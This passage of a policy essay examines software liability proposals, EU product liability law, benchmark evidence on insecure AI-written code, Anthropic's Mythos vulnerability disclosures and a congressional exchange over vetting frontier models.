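Cable gives three reasons. Every customer has the same code, so one flaw can hurt all of them at once. The losses then spread to people who never dealt with the vendor, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights in 2024. Finally, a few companies dominate many software markets, so bankrupting one of them could leave customers less safe. Four companies hold more than half the market for software that protects individual computers, and CrowdStrike alone has 20%.

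An obvious remedy is a cap on damages. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by Congress, proposed limiting liability to 15% of a vendor's annual revenue. Musser points out that the proposal did not say whether the cap applied to each customer or to all customers combined. If a vendor with revenue of $1 billion had 425 large customers that each lost $2 million, like the hospital above, it could owe the full $850 million under a per-customer cap but at most $150 million under a combined cap (the dollar figures are illustrative).

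If the cap applies to each customer separately, it allows up to $150 million per lawsuit, or $63.75 billion altogether. The customers' losses total $850 million, so the vendor would owe all of it and the cap would provide no real protection. If the cap applies to the total, the vendor pays no more than $150 million. The first 75 customers to recover their full losses would use up the money and the other 350 would get nothing, so every customer would have a reason to sue as quickly as possible.

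Musser considers several ways to limit liability. Congress could begin with products such as medical devices and self-driving cars, where a flaw can injure people but is less likely to harm everyone at once. It could ban class actions, but then individuals with small losses would almost never sue. Or it could let only a vendor's customers recover damages. This would also protect open source developers who do not sell their work, but patients and others harmed when a customer's systems fail could not recover, and they are a large part of Cable's reason for wanting liability.

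His most promising suggestion is to let a vendor facing ruinous claims combine them into a single class action that nobody can leave. The vendor would pay a set share of its annual profits into a fund, which the court would divide among everyone harmed. If a $150 million fund were divided equally among the 425 customers in the example, each would receive about $353,000, or 18 cents for every dollar lost. That is poor compensation for a hospital, but Cable's main concern is that vendors have too little reason to prevent flaws, and losing $150 million would give them a strong one.

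A safe harbor does not remove the need for such a limit. As Musser says, if every company always qualified, the requirements would be too weak to improve security much. Some vendors will not qualify, and Congress would have to decide how much they can lose. Cable's proposal mentions a safe harbor only once and does not yet address this.

### Where the law stands

The United States has no general federal law making vendors liable for insecure software, so vendors still rely on their license terms. In February 2025 Dempsey wrote that one would normally assume Biden's call for liability had died with the change of administration. He tried to revive it with arguments meant to appeal to Republicans. One was that flawed American software lets Chinese hackers into telephone networks from which the federal government is paying billions to remove Chinese equipment.

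He also suggested a way to begin without new product liability legislation. Vendors selling to the government would have to attest that their products do not contain certain well-known weaknesses. If a product turned out to have one that an available technique would have eliminated, the vendor would be liable. This would protect the government as a customer but not the hospital.

The political prospects for software liability look no better than they did when Cable testified. Green has left Congress, and Garbarino, who had asked how liability would work in practice, now chairs the full committee. Cable seems to have put the idea aside, at least for now. The three recommendations in his June 2026 opening statement concerned AI coding in government, open source software and American AI models. When the subcommittee's chairman asked how to protect small organizations, Cable again pointed to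 pressure from customers.

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which expressly treats software as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract or reduce it because a hacker also contributed to the damage. They can generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The directive exempts open source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

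But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain harms, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A patient injured because a default password let an attacker shut down a medical device could have a case against the manufacturer, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its $2 million.

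## Who is responsible for insecure code written by AI

Programmers now write less and less of the code, but most liability proposals are written for cases where a vendor's programmers made a mistake. At a House subcommittee hearing on June 4, 2026, which Hendrix transcribed, Cable said that the most productive engineers no longer write code and instead direct fleets of coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. He said that AI generates 75% of Google's new code and that agents write the vast majority of Corridor's.

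When an attacker exploits insecure code written by AI, at least three companies may have had a chance to prevent it: the one that shipped the product, the one that made the coding tool or the AI model behind it, and one whose model could have found the flaw first. Cable asks far more of the company that shipped the product than of the other two.

### The company that ships the code

In his May 2025 statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Cable wrote that companies adopting AI coding assistants must "enact guardrails now". He meant instructions and checks that stop agents from introducing vulnerabilities. In June 2026 he added that vendors "ought to be doing more" with the most advanced models to remove whole classes of vulnerability from their products.

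Cable's 2025 liability proposal covered preventable flaws in a manufacturer's products regardless of who wrote them, and he made no exception in his testimony for flaws written by AI. This seems right, because the vendor chooses the tool, decides how carefully to check its code, and makes money from the product.

People are doing less of that checking. In his written statement for the June hearing, part of a document that opens with Joyce (2026), *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Cable said companies had begun to release code that no person had reviewed, because human review was now what slowed them down most. In a talk a couple of weeks later, *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, Cable (2026) predicted that within six to twelve months AI would review most of the code that companies ship. A vendor could then hardly blame a careless programmer for insecure code, but it would still have chosen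 to let AI check code written by AI.

### The maker of the coding tool

In May 2025 Cable also told the committee there was a great opportunity to build in safeguards "at the point when these models are being trained". His June 2026 recommendations ask Congress to require guardrails at the organizations that use the tools, but do not ask for safeguards during training.

Cable's talk suggests a reason, which is that a model may know a programming language perfectly and still not know which hospital employees may open which records. His example was a flaw that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 allegedly introduced into a smart contract, a program that moves cryptocurrency automatically. Thieves took a couple of million dollars. Training cannot teach a model a company's private rules, so somebody has to supply them when the agent starts work.

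But SQL injection works the same way at every company. By Cable's reasoning about default passwords, the toolmaker should train its model to avoid this flaw, or block it automatically, at no extra charge. Corridor sells such protection separately, so it would presumably lose some business to a toolmaker that did this.

CISA came close to making that demand. Writing for the agency in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring argued that AI is a type of software and that its makers must make it secure to use out of the box. They were writing about attacks on AI systems rather than flaws in the code those systems write, but the principle easily extends to that code.

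### How often agents write flawed code

Cable told Congress in May 2025 that even the best models write vulnerable code 30% to 40% of the time. In June 2026 he said they introduce vulnerabilities "roughly a third of the time", but in his written statement he said that around a third of the code has "security or correctness issues". Both 2026 claims are based on BaxBench, an academic benchmark, and the written one appears to be accurate.

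*BaxBench* tests models on writing the server side of web applications. The researchers check whether each program works, then try to break into it. In their 2025 results, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs 62% of the time. On average across models, the researchers could exploit about half of the programs that worked.

If o1 was typical in that respect, then of every 100 programs it wrote, 38 would not work, 31 would work but have exploitable flaws, and 31 would work and be secure. The 31% with exploitable flaws would be close to the figure Cable gave Congress that year, but 69% would have security or correctness issues. If that 69% has since fallen to a third, the best models have improved a great deal, and the share with exploitable flaws must also be below a third unless every program now works. However, Cable's two spoken statements, heard one after the other, suggest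 almost no progress.

Even the correct figure applies to only one kind of task. Cable gave a range of 20% to 40% in his talk, and the published version includes a warning against treating the correct figure as the chance that any given piece of AI-written code is vulnerable.

A newer test is less encouraging. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* reports results on SusVibes, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark of 200 tasks covering 77 classes of vulnerability. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced working solutions 62.6% of the time and secure ones only 17.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced working solutions more often (73.7%) but secure ones less often (13.4%).

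Endor Labs, which also sells software security, concludes that more than 80% of AI-written code introduces vulnerabilities. That figure seems to include all code that wasn't counted as secure, even code that does not work, which is the same confusion as with BaxBench. But if all of GPT-5.4's secure solutions also worked, only about 28% of its working code was secure, which is still poor. The tasks probably invite more security mistakes than everyday programming does, and newer models may do better.

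Cable's other two figures come from Corridor. He said that 13% of agents' code changes contain vulnerabilities, and that giving an agent specific security guidance while it plans reduces vulnerabilities by 60% across Corridor's customers. A change can be one line or several thousand, so the 13% is not comparable to a benchmark score. Cable did not explain how Corridor identifies a vulnerability, how serious the flaws were, or what it compared the guided agents with.

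Cable cites academic work to support the general idea that guidance helps, and it probably does. It may also have a downside, since *BaxBench* found that security requirements make the task harder and somewhat reduce correctness.

### More code can mean more flaws

Cable also says that agents write more secure code per line than people do, though he gives no source. He worries about the volume of code. He says that GitHub, where many developers store their code, reported 14 times as much code committed in 2026 as in 2025, citing a post on X. He was speaking in June, so the 2026 figure must cover only part of the year or be a projection.

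Suppose programmers introduced 100 flaws in 2025. With 14 times as much code and the same rate of flaws, there would be 1,400. If every agent received guidance that cut the rate by 60%, as Corridor says its own does, 560 would remain. A 60% cut can offset only a 2.5-fold increase in code. Getting back to 100 flaws would require cutting the rate by about 93%.

This assumes that all the committed code reaches users, and that code written in 2025 had as many flaws per unit as unguided agents produce now. Neither is likely. Much of the new code is presumably experiments that nobody will release. And if Cable is right that agents are more careful than people, unguided agents introduce fewer flaws per unit than the programmers of 2025 did. If they introduce half as many, guidance would leave 280 flaws. Guidance would bring the total back to 100 only if they introduced about 82% fewer.

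The calculation supports Cable's point that an increase in the volume of code can outweigh an improvement in its quality, but it also suggests that guardrails as good as Corridor's would not be enough by themselves. It cannot predict breaches, because one serious flaw can do more damage than hundreds of small ones.

### The laboratory that finds the flaw

AI also finds flaws in old code written by people. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to roughly 50 large companies before any public release, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic has also used Mythos to search open source projects. Cable told the subcommittee that developers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 flaws Anthropic had disclosed.

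By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to company figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Some of those reports were probably recent, and Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* describes an industry convention of waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw, to allow time for a fix. Maintainers had fixed a somewhat larger share of the serious flaws, 75 of 530 (14%), according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

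By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes. The share fixed had doubled to 12%, but the number of unfixed reports had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The comparison is inexact because the later count includes findings by other Claude models and 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check. Some of these unchecked reports may be false alarms, though outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. Users also have to install a fix before it protects them.

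There are too few people to fix the flaws as fast as they are reported, and Techzine reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A laboratory that sends thousands of vulnerability reports to small teams is giving them work they did not ask for, a little like a manufacturer that leaves customers to change the default password. But the laboratory did not create the flaws, and attackers may find them anyway.

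Cable wants AI laboratories to give defenders access to their best models. He did not ask the laboratories to slow down, or to write or pay for the fixes. He also acknowledged that the evidence is mixed on whether each new model will bring another surge in discovered flaws. Mozilla credited Mythos with finding 271 flaws that it fixed in its Firefox browser, after finding 22 with an earlier model, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported only one.

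### What he wants Congress to do

Of the four remedies Cable recommended in June 2026, only one would bind companies. It would require federal agencies and their contractors to have guardrails when they use AI to write code, which would create customers for Corridor. The requirement would only partly address his 2025 complaint that federal purchasing rules neglect the security of the product itself, because a contractor could have guardrails and still deliver flawed code. The government would also have to test the finished code.

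He also wants vendors to rewrite old code in memory-safe languages, which prevent the flaws he considers most dangerous. In an older language such as C, a program that reads the fourth byte of a three-byte message may get whatever is stored next to the message in memory. In the published version of Cable's talk, the same read in Rust, a newer language, returns nothing. He prefers rewriting to endless patching because this protection holds even as hacking tools improve.

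Cable's best evidence comes from Android, Google's phone software. Memory flaws fell from 76% of its serious reported vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022, while Google wrote more of its new code in memory-safe languages. Google cautions that this is a correlation. The case supports using these languages for new code more directly than it supports rewriting existing code, since Google did not rewrite the whole system.

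Most of the flaws on Anthropic's published list are memory errors, as Cable would expect, and memory-safe languages are designed to prevent these. But the list also includes flaws that such a language would not have prevented, such as an SQL injection flaw in the publishing software Ghost and a flaw in the messaging program Rocket.Chat that let attackers skip the log-in and become administrators.

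Cable wants Congress to create a nonprofit and give it several billion dollars to rewrite and maintain critical open-source components. It could find new maintainers for neglected projects or sponsor a fork, a separate copy that somebody else develops. This would address code that the liability proposals leave out, since they generally exempt volunteers who give their code away. In his talk, Cable said that private companies share the responsibility, but he did not propose making them contribute. Money could ease the shortage of maintainers, but a fork helps only if companies using the old version switch to it.

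The last remedy is public support for American open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Cable wrote in his statement that Chinese models such as Kimi and Qwen rivaled the frontier models of three to six months earlier at a fraction of the cost, and that the United States had no frontier open-weight model. He told the subcommittee that American companies use the Chinese models because those perform best, and that the answer is a better American alternative with safeguards.

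This would reduce dependence on China, but it makes responsibility harder to assign. Anyone who can modify a model can try to remove its safeguards, and its maker cannot recall the copies. A company that runs and alters its own copy would have to take on some duties that the maker of a closed model can perform.

### The exchange with Seth Magaziner

Two days before the hearing, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for the government to examine frontier models before release. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, said the country was fortunate that Anthropic had warned the government and major technology companies about Mythos. He asked what would have happened if the company had released the model to everyone, or sold it to Vladimir Putin or the highest bidder. He said that under a voluntary system "we are just crossing our fingers", and asked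 the witnesses whether vetting should be mandatory.

Cable answered first. He said the best protection was to use today's models to strengthen defenses, since software rewritten in a memory-safe language would also resist certain attacks by future models. He was glad the White House had taken a voluntary approach. He agreed that the right defenders had to get these capabilities, but thought wider access to the models would, on balance, help defenders act before their adversaries.

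Magaziner asked again what would stop a developer from selling such a model to the highest bidder. Cable replied that open-weight models were only a couple of months behind, so adversaries could already use similar capabilities.

Magaziner was not persuaded. Some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him that Mythos helped them find thousands of vulnerabilities they had not known about. He said it was "very dangerous" to let each developer decide whether defenders got a head start, and he thought a vetting process of about 30 days did not have to be onerous.

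In a second round he asked which agency should do the vetting, and then what else the government should do. Cable answered the last question, saying that finding and fixing flaws one at a time was necessary but not enough. He again pointed to rewriting existing code on a large scale and preventing flaws in new code. Magaziner closed by calling the administration's earlier hands-off approach a mistake.

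Cable did not really answer the question about the highest bidder. If rivals are two months behind, a 30-day head start is half the available time, and a bank with a large security staff could do a lot with it. The head start would help open source projects much less, because most of the bugs Anthropic has reported to them remain unfixed after far longer than 30 days. Cable's long-term remedy is sound, but the rewriting it requires has barely begun, and vetting would not prevent that rewriting.

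His position also contrasts with what he said about software vendors, for whom he created a voluntary pledge and then argued that it was not enough. He may see a difference between punishing a company for shipping a preventable flaw and delaying a tool that could remove one, but he did not explain this to Magaziner.

He supported access again later in June, when he joined an open letter urging the White House to lift export controls on Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. According to Hendrix in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Alex Stamos, Corridor's chief product officer, organized the letter.

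### Regulation and liability for AI developers

Cable does not oppose all regulation. Fox News' *AI cybersecurity expert warns of hacker threats, discusses regulation* summarizes an interview in which he spoke of "the need for regulation". The summary does not specify what he would regulate, so his remark may not conflict with his support for voluntary vetting. He could have meant something like the guardrail requirement.

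Cable did not call for liability in his written or oral testimony in June 2026. The subject came up that year in a podcast interview, Resilient Cyber's *AI and the Future of Secure Coding*. The episode's description lists liability and mandatory disclosure among the directions in which he sees regulation heading, though this does not mean he recommends them. It also mentions the danger of policy that is "too heavy or too absent".

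If Congress made vendors liable for their products, vendors would put some pressure on toolmakers to make safer tools. But a toolmaker could disclaim responsibility in its license, as vendors do now, and a small vendor would have little power to object. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

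That wording seems to fit an agent that breaks into a network better than one that writes a flawed program for a paying customer. At the June hearing, Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked who would be responsible under current law in a related case, where an AI system defending a city's water supply wrongly shuts it down. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said he did not know.
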